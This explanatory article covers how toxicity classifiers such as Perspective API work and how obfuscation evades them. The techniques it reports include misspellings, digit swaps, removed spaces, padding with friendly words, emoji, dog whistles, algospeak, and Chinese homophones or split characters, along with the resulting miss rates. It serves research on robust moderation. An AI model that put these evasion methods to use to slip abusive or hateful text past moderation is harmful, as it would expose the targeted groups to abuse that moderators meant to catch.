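# Coded language, dog whistles and obfuscation that evade toxicity scoring

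## What does a toxicity score measure, and how can harmful text score low?

A toxicity score rates how rude, abusive or similarly offensive a text appears, usually as a number from 0 to 1. A program called a classifier reads the text and assigns the score. Websites use these scores to hold comments back or queue them for a human moderator, and social scientists use them to study abuse across millions of posts. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use them to clean the text a model learns from and to check what the finished model writes.

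A toxicity score is a stand-in for an ethical norm, for instance that people should not demean or threaten one another, but the score can fail to match the norm. A writer who misspells an insult, or replaces it with an emoji, a mild phrase or a word that only insiders understand, may lower the score while still conveying the insult. Coded language is any wording that hides a meaning from some readers or machines while others can recover it. It is one reason harmful text scores low. Another is faults in the scoring tool, so anyone who wants to know how a code affects a score must first know how reliable the score is without the code.

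### From labelled comments to a decision

To build a classifier, developers collect comments and ask raters to label them. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the best-known scorer, has published several of the resulting datasets. One holds about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, labeled by 5,000 crowd-workers; another holds about two million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017. Training adjusts a model's parameters to bring its outputs for such comments as close as possible to the raters' labels. For a new comment x, the trained model returns a score s(x). The model learns which patterns of characters and words went with which labels and applies those patterns to new text, but no one ever tells it the norm.

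A score by itself changes nothing on a website. Someone has to choose a threshold t and act on every comment for which s(x) ≥ t. To say when that action is a mistake one needs a second quantity, which the classifier cannot supply. Let h(x) be 1 if informed judges hold that x breaks the norm, and 0 if they hold that it does not. Two errors are then possible:

- A miss is a harmful text that stays under the threshold: h(x) = 1 and s(x) < t.
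- A false alarm is a harmless text that reaches it: h(x) = 0 and s(x) ≥ t.

The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that the classifier labels harmless, or Pr(s(x) < t | h(x) = 1). Some papers describe it from the attacker's perspective and call it the attack success rate.

Whether a comment counts as toxic depends on the threshold as well as the score. Jigsaw's scorer is Perspective API, a service that other programs call over the internet. Its documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, gives "You are an idiot" as a comment that may score 0.8. An unofficial copy of the documentation at modsys suggests that a platform with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. That platform would publish the insult. The Perspective plugin for Discourse, a forum program, comes with similar advice to ask writers to reconsider at about 0.85 and to alert moderators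 at about 0.9. Researchers who need a yes-or-no label have often set the threshold at 0.5. A forum can therefore miss an undisguised insult that a study would count as toxic. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and a miss rate is hard to interpret unless the threshold is also given.

The score-norm gap is the difference between a text's toxicity score and how informed judges would rate the text under the norm. It is a broader concept than a miss because the gap can grow without changing the decision. If a misspelling lowers an insult's score from 0.99 to 0.91, a platform with a threshold of 0.9 still catches it, but the gap has grown because the insult is just as harmful as before.

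h(x) is also hard to obtain. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85 per cent of the comments they rated. Taken together, they rated 53 per cent of the dataset "not toxic", 39 per cent slightly or moderately toxic, and 8 per cent very or extremely toxic. Such disagreement limits what any single number can mean. Coded language adds another problem, because raters who do not know the code will agree that the text is harmless, however many of them there are. This is why h(x) is defined in terms of informed judges.

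### Perspective's definition and its labels

Google and Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 with newspapers in mind. According to Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, staff at the *New York Times* were then reading an average of 11,000 comments a day before publication, and the paper could open only about a tenth of its articles to comment. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that the *Times* later tripled the number of such articles, and that the tool reached over 1,000 partners and 18 languages, with almost two billion uses a day. In 2021, Jigsaw had reported 500 million requests a day. The service was free and returned a plain number in a tenth of a second, which largely explains why researchers adopted it too.

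Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave the conversation. Perspective also scores narrower attributes, such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack, but most research has used only the general toxicity attribute.

The definition sets two conditions: the comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and it must be likely to drive someone away. The raters worked to a looser rule. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the labelling scheme joined the conditions with "or", so either one was enough for a rater to mark a comment toxic. Google's announcement had also used "or", describing the score as a measure of similarity to comments that people had called "toxic" or likely to make someone leave. Conversation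 AI, the research initiative that made the models, uses similar wording. Raters could therefore label a coarse joke among friends toxic even though it drives nobody away and so doesn't meet the definition.

Neither version is the same as a rule against demeaning people. A polite remark that some group is unfit for skilled work demeans its members but may not drive anyone away, least of all people who agree with it. The assumption that toxicity makes people leave is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there, and an observational study in which toxic Twitter conversations had larger and deeper reply trees than other conversations.

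### What goes into the number, and what it means when it comes out

Perspective scores a short piece of text without any information about who is speaking, to whom, or what came before, so the same words get the same score in any context. Hartmann and colleagues trace several known failures to this missing context. The scorer marks replies that argue against hate as hateful, flags slurs that a group has reclaimed, and misses hate that depends on background knowledge. They also report that the system scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from the published documentation.

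Adding context, the obvious remedy, has helped less than one would hope. In research that Jigsaw lists among its publications, raters who could see the preceding comment changed a significant share of their judgements, but giving toxicity classifiers the same context did not appear to improve them. This makes scoring comments in isolation more defensible than the critique suggests. Information about the speaker or the history of a phrase might still help, but the experiment did not test either.

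If toxicity scores were calibrated, 80 per cent of all comments scoring 0.8 would be toxic. The documentation that the GitHub user quotes encourages this reading by explaining 0.8 as eight readers in ten. Hartmann and colleagues reply that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, and few real forums have so high a share. Suppose that 0.8 is exactly right for the balanced dataset. The evidence in the comment then favours "toxic" by 4 to 1. In a forum where one comment in twenty is toxic, the odds are 1 to 19 before reading the comment and 4 to 19 after, which is a probability of about 17 per cent. Moderators there who took 0.8 at face value would be wrong about most of the comments they removed. In studies of coded language, a single score is therefore weak evidence of how far it has strayed from the norm. Comparing a matched pair, two equally harmful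 texts of which one is plain and the other coded, is more reliable because it only requires measuring how far the score moves.

Two Perspective scores can be compared only if the same version of the model produced both. Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, gave users no way to call an older version, and said that it could not announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how this affected RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences that researchers use to test whether a language model will continue a text in a toxic way. Its makers had used Perspective to draw 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, and had split each sentence into an opening (the prompt) and a continuation. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text with Perspective in February 2023,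 two to three years after the original scoring. They report a 49 per cent fall in toxic prompts (those scoring above 0.5), although their printed counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46 per cent. The number of whole sentences in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" (internet of things) dropped from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for a sentence beginning "Arthropods are invertebrate animals" dropped from 0.84 to 0.11. Another 232 prompts became toxic, with the largest increases for swear words in unusual spellings or compounds, one of which rose from 0.21 to 0.91. The newer model was probably closer to the norm on such items. But nobody outside Jigsaw could tell when the model had changed, and people kept comparing old scores with new ones. In HELM, a running comparison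 of language models that had been live for about six months, rescoring changed the main toxicity figure of 13 of the 37 models and the rank of 24. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd even though its outputs were the same. Likewise, a study that found a coded term lowered the score shows this only for the classifier as it was that year.

### The same habit behind both errors

Perspective is good at detecting plain abuse. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) describes a test in which Perspective correctly classified all nine sentences of an older test set as toxic, while two other neural models were erratic. The paper mainly concerns negation, which reverses the meaning of an insult but can leave its toxicity score high. One would expect this of a model that has learnt which words tend to appear in toxic text but is less able to recognise what a sentence claims.

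False alarms over identity terms show how a model learns to associate particular words with toxicity. In Jigsaw's early evaluations, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports a score of 32 per cent for "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" and 3 per cent for the same sentence with "French man" in place of "Black woman". Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces the problem to the training data, where an audit found that most comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender had toxic labels. Abusive comments name these groups more often than other comments do, so the model learned to associate the names themselves with toxicity.

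If a scorer treats words as warnings because raters condemned the comments containing them, it can miss a harmful comment that has none of those words. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case that requires no deliberate evasion, in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. They also cite work on tweets by members of the US Congress in which human coders had marked political incivility. Perspective's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms, never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold. Incivility is not quite what Jigsaw set out to measure, and part of the critics' complaint is that researchers kept using the score for things outside its definition. The same critics note that Perspective still outperformed academic models at finding hate speech in real-world samples, and that its failures are well known partly because Jigsaw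 published so much. Closed competitors may perform worse, but nobody can check them.

### Filtering, labelling and grading

How widely Perspective's errors spread depends on who relied on its scores. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective and sorted them by hand. Of these, 83 use it as a baseline for comparison with other detectors, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion, and 29 to filter training data. The remaining 18 critique the tool itself. The search was systematic but incomplete, since tracing dataset citations turned up twelve papers that the search terms had missed. One author did the labelling, and a language model used as a check agreed with about 80 per cent of the labels for type of use, so the totals are more reliable than the finer divisions.

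Developers and researchers used toxicity scores in three ways when building language models. First, developers scored training data and removed documents that scored too high, as Google and DeepMind have both reported doing. Second, researchers treated Perspective's scores as correct labels for training other classifiers, or for training methods that steer a text generator away from abuse. Third, they used the scores to evaluate outputs. RealToxicityPrompts and HELM both use Perspective to score a model's continuations and report how many are rated toxic, though in some cases the model had already been trained on text filtered with the same scorer.

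Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A commenter who wants a post to stay up and a company that wants a clean safety result both have a reason to lower the toxicity score, and the easiest way to lower it may not remove the harm.

### The end of Perspective and what replaces it

Jigsaw plans to shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and falling demand for a stand-alone tool. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 datasets through Perspective and released the scores of 5.9 million texts, so that later researchers will still have a fixed record of the last version.

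Some of the alternatives are also fixed scorers. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen set categories, and the model may change while its name stays the same. Other alternatives let users define what should be flagged. The two open-weight models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) label content by reasoning from a policy that the user supplies. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma also accept a policy as a prompt. Discourse plans to replace its fixed toxicity models with a language model whose prompt each community can rewrite, because the fixed models flagged too much in easygoing forums.

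A written policy conveys the norm to a model more directly than a set of past moderation decisions does, and it can name known codes. The model may still fail to recognise those codes in use. Older kinds of classifier also remain in use. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a system for sensitive domains such as self-harm in which small, fast classifiers select content for a slower reasoning model to judge. OpenAI tunes the small classifiers to miss little, but any coded text they do miss never reaches the reasoning model, which might have understood it. Hartmann and colleagues also object that whoever writes the prompt now defines toxicity, and that people track prompt versions no better than they tracked model versions.

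### Five ways of hiding a meaning

Codes differ in what a reader must know to decode them, and obfuscation requires the least knowledge. It changes a word's written form, through spelling, symbols or emoji, but keeps its meaning. For example, one prompt that Pozzobon and colleagues rescored is a harmless remark about wearing shorts that contains "a*s". Anyone who knows the usual spelling fills in the letter without noticing, but the masked form may have been too rare in a model's training data for the model to connect it with the plain one. This prompt scored 0.23 at first and 0.67 after retraining.

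A euphemism is a milder or indirect expression used in place of a direct one, such as "collateral damage" for civilians killed in an attack. Both words are correctly spelt and inoffensive, and the reader has to know the idiom to understand them. Most adults know it, and a model trained on enough news text learns it too. People use euphemisms out of tact as well as to deceive.

Algospeak is distinguished by its motive: users adopt substitute words and spellings because they expect automated moderation. The usual example is "unalive" for "kill" or "die". A reader must know the convention to decode it, and it helps to know that users believe a platform will remove or bury posts containing the plain word. Someone describing a bereavement has as much reason to write "unalive" as someone making a threat, so algospeak is poor evidence of harm. A classifier that learnt to treat the word as toxic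 would catch more harmful posts but also flag more harmless ones.

A dog whistle has an ordinary meaning for most hearers and a second, often hateful, meaning for an in-group. "Cosmopolitan" usually means worldly or at home in many countries, but in some political speech it refers to Jews as people whose loyalty lies elsewhere. To recognise the second meaning, a reader needs the history of that usage and some idea of who is speaking to whom. A tool that scores text in isolation doesn't get this information. When researchers replaced slurs with dog whistles in otherwise hateful sentences, the toxicity score fell. Unlike someone who writes "a*s" or "unalive", a speaker who uses a dog whistle can claim to have meant the innocent sense, which is nearly always a possible reading and often the right one.

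Implicit toxicity is harm conveyed by inference, without overtly abusive words, and it doesn't always involve coded language. An example from the research literature is "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". The words have their ordinary meanings, but the reader has to supply the missing premise, that hiring more women would mean lowering standards, and then see that this demeans women.

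These kinds of evasion overlap. "Unalive" is both a euphemism and algospeak, and a dog whistle is usually a form of implicit toxicity. They also cause errors at different stages of scoring. A rater will recognize "a*s" as the word it disguises, so more labelled examples should teach the classifier to recognize it too, and the rescoring suggests that they did. But a rater who doesn't know the second meaning of "cosmopolitan" will label the sentence harmless, and the classifier will learn that mistake, which more data from the same raters would reinforce.

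## Why do misspellings, symbols and emoji lower the score?

A misspelling lowers a toxicity score by removing a pattern the classifier has learnt to associate with toxicity. The best-known example dates from February 2017, when Perspective was new. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) typed "It's stupid and wrong" into the service's demonstration page and got a score of 89 per cent. When they swapped two letters to make "It's stuipd and wrong", the score fell to 17 per cent. English readers would see the same insult in both sentences, so the misspelt one should not score lower.

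### From letters to tokens

A model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into units, or tokens, and gives each one a number. The model has a list of learned values for each token. "Stupid" occurs in many comments that raters labelled toxic, so training gives it values that raise the score.

The simplest tokenizers split text at spaces and keep a fixed vocabulary of whole words from the training data. They replace every other word with the same "unknown" marker. If "stupid" in "it's stupid and wrong" is respelt in a way that isn't in the vocabulary, the detector receives "it's", unknown, "and", "wrong", and cannot tell whether the missing word was "stupid" or "late".

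Logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up one weight per word, shows what this does to the score. If b is a constant and w₁ to wₙ are the weights of the words, then

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁ + … + wₙ)).

Suppose b is −2, "stupid" has a weight of 4, and the other words and the unknown marker have weights of 0. The original sentence scores 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 0.88. The misspelled one scores 1 / (1 + e^2), or 0.12. These weights are invented, but the drop in score is about as large as the one on Perspective's page.

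A real detector also learns a weight for the unknown marker, and that weight depends on what happened to be in the training data. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that seemed unusually good at telling swearing from hate speech, because it passed 89 per cent of a set of offensive but non-hateful tweets. Its small vocabulary lacked, on average, over 40 per cent of the words in each of these tweets, and training had tied the unknown marker to harmless text.

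Later language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, use subword tokens. The tokenizer gives a common word its own token and splits a rare string into shorter pieces. "Stupid" would normally be one token, while "stuipd" might become "stu", "ip" and "d", depending on the tokenizer. The misspelling is no longer an unknown word, but the model still doesn't receive the token for "stupid", and the fragments appear in so many unrelated strings that training hasn't linked any of them to insults. A large model can learn that this sequence of fragments means "stupid" if it appears often enough in the training data.

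Some detectors count short runs of characters instead of words, so they can keep some evidence of a misspelled insult that a word-based detector would miss entirely. The two that Gröndahl and colleagues tested used runs of one to five characters. Ignoring spaces, "stupid" contains 20 such runs, and nine of them survive in "stuipd". Six of the nine are single letters, which carry almost no meaning, and the others are "st", "tu" and "stu".

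Readers don't need every letter in its place to recognize a word. Gröndahl and colleagues drew on a finding from cognitive psychology that letters in the middle of a word matter less for reading than the first and last. The rest of the sentence also helps, since few English words resemble "stuipd" and fewer still fit before "and wrong". Writers can disguise an insult only so far, because it has no effect if readers can't recognize it. The clues readers use are all in the text, so a classifier could in principle use them too.

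### Demonstrations in 2017 and 2018

Hosseini and colleagues altered nine sample phrases from Perspective's own page by doubling or swapping letters, or by putting punctuation or spaces inside a word. The changes lowered the phrases' scores from between 79 and 91 per cent to between 2 and 20 per cent. They could see only the scores, not the model, and they describe an adversary who keeps trying changes until one works. Because the nine examples were chosen successes, they show that evasion was possible, but not how often it would succeed. They also report that Perspective was fairly robust to random misspellings of toxic words, and that it gave most misspelt or meaningless words a score of 34 per cent.

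The experimenters also negated the phrases. "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 83 per cent, far higher than the misspelt insult, as one would expect of a model that responds to individual words.

A year later, Gröndahl and colleagues tested the same altered phrases again. The average score had risen from 0.14 in 2017 to 0.72, and "It's stuipd and wrong" scored 0.82, compared with 0.88 for the plain version. Jigsaw had evidently updated the model. It is harder to tell whether the update made the model better at handling misspellings in general, because these nine phrases had been public for a year.

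The main experiment in Gröndahl and colleagues' paper tested seven hate-speech detectors from earlier research. The team altered only the hateful texts in each detector's test set and measured F1 for the hateful class. The table below shows the figures for five of the detectors. Their training and test data differed, so the figures are best compared within each row.

| Detector | Unaltered | Letters exchanged | Digits for letters | Spaces removed | Common words added |
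|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-based, logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Character-based, neural network | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Word-based, logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Word-based, recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Word-based, convolutional and recurrent network | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

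The more complex word-based networks did no better than the simple one against digits or missing spaces. A word-based detector processes a text without spaces as one long unknown word, and no later stage of the network can recover the information the tokenizer discarded. The character-based detectors also lost accuracy, but their performance never collapsed.

### Hiding a word and diluting it

The last column of the table records a different kind of change. The team left the hateful text unchanged and added between 10 and 50 common English words after it. The classifier still counts the insult as evidence of toxicity, but it counts the added words as evidence against toxicity. In the invented example above, four friendly words with a weight of −0.5 each would lower the plain insult's score from 0.88 to 0.5.

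Summing the evidence from the whole text is reasonable for most classification tasks, since a review with more praise in it probably is more favourable. But Gröndahl and colleagues point out that adding abuse to a friendly message makes it abusive, while adding friendly words to an abusive message leaves the abuse in place. A summed score doesn't account for this asymmetry. Adding a swear word to "You are great" did raise Perspective's score from 0.03 to 0.82, but the sentence is still a compliment, so this too looks like a response to single words.

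The paper's title comes from an attack that combined the two methods by removing the spaces and adding the word "love". F1 fell to 0.01 or less for every word-based detector, and to 0.52 and 0.55 for the character-based ones. On Perspective, the scores for all nine of the 2017 phrases dropped from 0.88 or more to 0.37 or less.

Correcting the spelling of a padded text does not help detection, because the words are already spelled correctly. Training on padded examples worked much better and brought the two character-based detectors back to 0.68 and 0.72.

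### What an emoji does in a sentence

An explanation based on spelling doesn't fit emoji well, because an emoji may not stand for any particular word. Sometimes it depicts a thing or an action, as when a gun emoji replaces "shoot". Sometimes it stands for a word by convention. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) found in *Hatemoji* that Twitter users commonly used the emoji of a person wearing a turban to mean Muslims, although its official description doesn't mention religion. An emoji can also change the tone of a whole sentence. "My new manager is a woman" is neutral, but adding a disgusted face after it makes it demeaning.

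Kirk and colleagues built a test suite, HatemojiCheck, around seven such uses. It has 3,930 short English statements about six groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people and Muslims. Of these, 2,126 are original cases and 1,804 are minimal variants, which replace the group with a neutral target such as pizza, change the sentiment from negative to positive, remove the emoji or replace it with words. The variants show whether a model got the original right for the right reason.

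The team tested Perspective's identity-attack attribute with a threshold of 0.5. It flagged 98 per cent of hateful statements that named the group in words, but only 14 per cent when an emoji stood for the group. When emoji replaced both the group and the threat or insult, it flagged none.

Perspective was right about 94 per cent of the statements in which an emoji replaced only the threatening verb. When the writers replaced the threat with an expression of affection for the same group, it was right about only 20 per cent and called the rest hateful. It seems to have been responding to the name of the group and ignoring the emoji. Similarly, it flagged 73 per cent of the neutral sentences followed by a hostile emoji, but also 65 per cent of the neutral sentences with no emoji. Google's own audit had found this association between identity terms and toxicity in its training data.

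To test whether training could help, Kirk and colleagues asked ten annotators to write emoji statements that a model would misclassify. The starting model had been trained on a large collection of text-only hate speech, and it misclassified over 60 per cent of the annotators' entries. The team retrained the model on the results and repeated the process twice, producing 5,912 examples in total, half of them variants with the opposite label. After training on about 2,000 emoji examples from the first round, the model's F1 on the new emoji statements rose from 0.49 to 0.77, while its F1 on text-only hate hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. The next two rounds brought almost no further improvement.

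On HatemojiCheck, the retrained models got 87 to 88 per cent of statements right, compared with 69 per cent for Perspective and 78 per cent for the starting model. They recognised 83 per cent of the statements in which an emoji stood for the group. However, the first retrained model still treated mentions of the groups as a sign of hate, and called more than half of the neutral "My new manager is…" sentences hateful. The statements are short and built from templates, so a high score rules out certain weaknesses but does not show that a model will work well on real posts.

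### Repairing the text or changing the model

Spelling normalisation corrects the text before the classifier sees it. Hosseini and colleagues suggested this in 2017 and warned that it might increase false alarms. Gröndahl and colleagues put an ordinary spell-checker in front of their detectors. On exchanged letters, it raised F1 from 0.27 to 0.68 for the last detector in the table, but only from 0.30 to 0.37 for the word-based logistic regression. Digits in place of letters ought to be easier to correct, since a fixed rule can reverse a fixed substitution. A spell-checker misses an altered form that is itself a correct word, and it will sometimes change a surname or dialect word that the writer intended.

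A developer can add altered examples to the training data. In Gröndahl and colleagues' tests, this recovered most of the performance lost when letters were swapped or replaced with digits. It didn't help word-based detectors when spaces were removed, because each comment became a single new word that would never occur again. Hosseini and colleagues had already objected that nobody can train on every variant of every word.

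Artificial variants may also differ from the ones people write. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, therefore collected over 600,000 altered spellings from real online text and used them both to attack classifiers and to train a more robust version of BERT. They report that this version handled human-written variants of toxic text better than Perspective did. Ye and Le (2023), in *NoisyHate*, published a test set of alterations by real users, which still worked against BERT, the related model RoBERTa, and Perspective. Such collections become outdated as users think of new spellings, but they give models examples of variants that people have actually used.

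The most thorough change is to give up the fixed vocabulary. Jigsaw and Google did this in the model that Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe in *A New Generation of Perspective API*. It takes in the raw bytes that computers use to store text, which for English means one byte per letter. At each position the model considers blocks of one, two, three and four bytes. It scores each block, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the blocks in those proportions:

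X̂ᵢ = Σ_b P_{b,i} X_{b,i}

Here X_{b,i} is the model's representation of the block of length b at position i, and P_{b,i} is its weight. The model learns how to group letters while it learns to recognise toxicity, and further training can change the grouping. A tokenizer with a fixed vocabulary splits the text before it reaches the model, and the way it splits text stays the same during training.

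To test the byte-level design, Lees and colleagues replaced letters in English comments with symbols or strings that resemble them, raising the probability of replacing each letter in steps from 0 to 50 per cent. Every model got worse as the probability rose, but the byte-level model did better than the others at every level above zero, though it had never trained on such text. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. After training on comments with 30 per cent of their letters altered, the byte-level model recovered fully, with an AUC of 0.860. A comparable subword model reached 0.845, about 0.02 below its result on clean text. With extra training on Kirk and colleagues' emoji examples, the byte-level model also scored slightly higher on HatemojiCheck than Kirk and colleagues' best model, with an F1 of up to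 0.933 against 0.910.

The byte-level model had only a modest advantage, and it still had to be trained on altered text before its performance recovered. On ordinary English comments it did marginally worse than a subword model built for the purpose (0.977 against 0.982). Jigsaw launched it in December 2021 for ten new languages and left English on an older model, planning to move the remaining languages later. This affects how to interpret *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023), which found "troubling shortcomings" in Perspective after the update. If English comments were still going to the older model, a bad result on them would not count against the byte-level design.

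### Sound and shape in Chinese and Korean

English obfuscation mostly works by making a word look slightly wrong. Chinese offers more ways to disguise a word, because writers can use a character's sound as well as its shape, and many characters sound the same. A writer can replace a character with a homophone, which is correctly written but has an unrelated meaning, and the reader can recognize the intended word by its sound. A writer can also split a character into its parts. For example, "add" (加) consists of "strength" (力) and "mouth" (口), and a reader who sees those two side by side can recombine them.

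In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) took 4,582 Chinese sentences, half of them offensive, and replaced 30 per cent of the characters with homophones or emoji. Many of the emoji also relied on sound, such as a picture of grass for a swear word that sounds like "grass". OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions in Chinese, had an average F1 over the two classes of 0.80 on the original sentences, 0.73 on the homophone versions and 0.75 on the emoji versions.

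Xiao and colleagues also gave the models the pronunciation in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, and concluded that this made every model worse. In their own results, however, GPT-4o improved slightly on homophones, from 0.727 to 0.741. Their examples also show that a model can reach the correct verdict while misreading part of a post. GPT-4o correctly called one altered post offensive and identified the insult in it, but it read two other characters as a reference to domestic violence, where a human annotator understood that the writer had mocked someone.

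Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, widened the range to eight kinds of change and tested nine language models on about 20,000 altered texts. Homophones reduced detection the most. With Chinese instructions, OpenAI's o3-mini detected 92 per cent of the toxic texts in their original form but 49 per cent with homophones. Alibaba's Qwen-turbo dropped less, from 91 to 68 per cent. Replacing simplified characters with traditional ones did not reduce detection, presumably because the models had been trained on plenty of text in both scripts. GPT-4o did much worse with English instructions, detecting only 21 per cent of the homophone texts, compared with 49 per cent with Chinese instructions.

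Yang and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on just ten altered examples. Its detection of toxic texts with split characters rose from 59 to 98 per cent, but the share of harmless texts it flagged also rose, from under 3 to about 31 per cent. When native speakers checked its explanations for the split characters, they found that it had misread 74 per cent of them. The model had apparently learnt to flag more texts without learning to read the characters. Putting ten examples in the prompt instead raised detection of split characters to 87 per cent and false alarms to only 4 per cent, but misreadings were just as common. Ten examples are very few, and the paper leaves open what effect a larger set would have.

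Korean writing joins consonants and vowels into syllable blocks, so a writer can change part of a syllable and leave the rest readable. For *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected such alterations from sites including Booking.com and Google Maps. They sorted the alterations into changes of sound, appearance, script, and syllable order or spacing, plus the insertion of stray symbols. English equivalents would be "krazy kat" for sound and "fnuny sentnece" for order. The researchers applied the resulting rules to pairs of toxic and neutral sentences to make the KOTOX dataset.

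After training on plain Korean, XLM-R, a multilingual classifier, scored an F1 of 95 on plain sentences and 54 on the altered ones. After training on KOTOX, it scored 96 on the plain sentences and 90 on the altered ones. The neutral sentences had undergone the same alterations as the toxic ones, so the model could not succeed by treating every odd spelling as toxic. GPT-4o-mini lacked this safeguard if its ten Chinese examples were all toxic. The same rules produced KOTOX's training and test sentences, so the score of 90 is weak evidence of how well the model would handle alterations outside those rules.

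### How much of the gap remains

The best models probably now score simple respellings of toxic English words almost as high as the standard spellings, but the evidence is indirect. By 2018 Perspective scored "stuipd" almost as high as "stupid", and the rescoring by Pozzobon and colleagues suggests later gains on oddly spelt swear words. Large language models were also trained on far more misspelt text than any of these classifiers. None of this evidence measures how often current models miss respelt toxic words.

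The nearest direct measurement is for Chinese. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on texts with characters split into their parts or replaced by similar-looking symbols from other scripts. Two annotators who saw the altered characters without context named the original 99 per cent of the time. The models' miss rate rose by 6.1 percentage points on average, and by 12.5 points when the alterations covered the whole text. Altering the words that carried the insult or threat hurt detection more than altering the words around them, as one would expect if the classifier depends on recognising particular words.

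False alarms rose as well, by 4.7 points. Only 76 per cent of the models' correct verdicts on unaltered text stayed correct after alteration, yet accuracy fell by just 5 points, so many wrong verdicts must have become right. Alteration seems to have changed verdicts in both directions rather than only making the models miss toxic text. Some of this instability may come from the labels. The models' verdicts matched the reference labels for only about 65 per cent of unaltered texts in the most closely matched subset, and the human annotators had often disagreed before they settled on those labels.

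Telling the models to expect disguised characters improved their results by less than two points. Giving them the text as an image, so that they could use its shape as a person does, helped with foreign symbols but made split characters harder. Wang and colleagues also compared each model's description of the input, the message it recovered and its judgment of that message, and found errors at all three stages. In many cases the model recovered the sentence but its judgment of whether the sentence was harmful differed from the reference label, a mismatch that better reading would not fix.

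## Why do euphemisms and algospeak outrun word lists?

A misspelt insult still resembles the original, so a model that handles spelling variations well can recover it. Only usage connects a euphemism like "pot" to "marijuana", and a classifier or a list of banned words captures that usage at a single point in time.

### How a substitute word gains and loses its meaning

Most newly coined substitutes don't spread. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a study of coded wording in Chinese online reviews, found 184 distinct coded expressions, 111 of which appeared only once. A small number were used repeatedly and became shared conventions.

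Readers can learn a new code without an explanation if the context narrows down its meaning. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, give the example of a complaint that vendors' "ice" is less pure than they claim. Few people would think "ice" here means frozen water. After enough such sentences, members of a community know the meaning without guessing.

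Outsiders can learn from the same sentences. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes a trade-off: the further a writer departs from ordinary wording, the fewer people understand, until most of the audience can no longer follow. Anyone who wants a large audience has to stop before then, which gives moderators a fair chance of understanding too. Once moderators ban the substitute, its users can invent another, and Zhu and colleagues describe moderators as always one step behind. The old code may survive anyway. "Pot" has meant marijuana for decades, although the police have always known what it means.

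Polite language has a similar cycle, called the euphemism treadmill. *A Report on the Euphemisms Detection Shared Task* (Lee, Feldman and Peng, 2022) credits the term to the psychologist Steven Pinker. People adopt a mild word for something unpleasant, the word comes to sound unpleasant itself, and they move on to a milder one. "Toilet" was once a euphemism, but many Americans now prefer "restroom". A code becomes useless once it is discovered, which can happen much faster than a euphemism becomes impolite. Both processes leave a classifier with out-of-date examples.

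### Why an accurate classifier goes stale

Developers usually test a classifier on held-back comments from the same collection as its training data. Those comments contain the same slang, so a good result shows only that the classifier has learnt the usage of that period. In the notation used earlier, it approximates p₁(h = 1 | x), the probability that a text x breaks the norm given what its words meant in year 1. A year later its users need p₂(h = 1 | x), and the held-back comments give no information about how p₂ differs from p₁.

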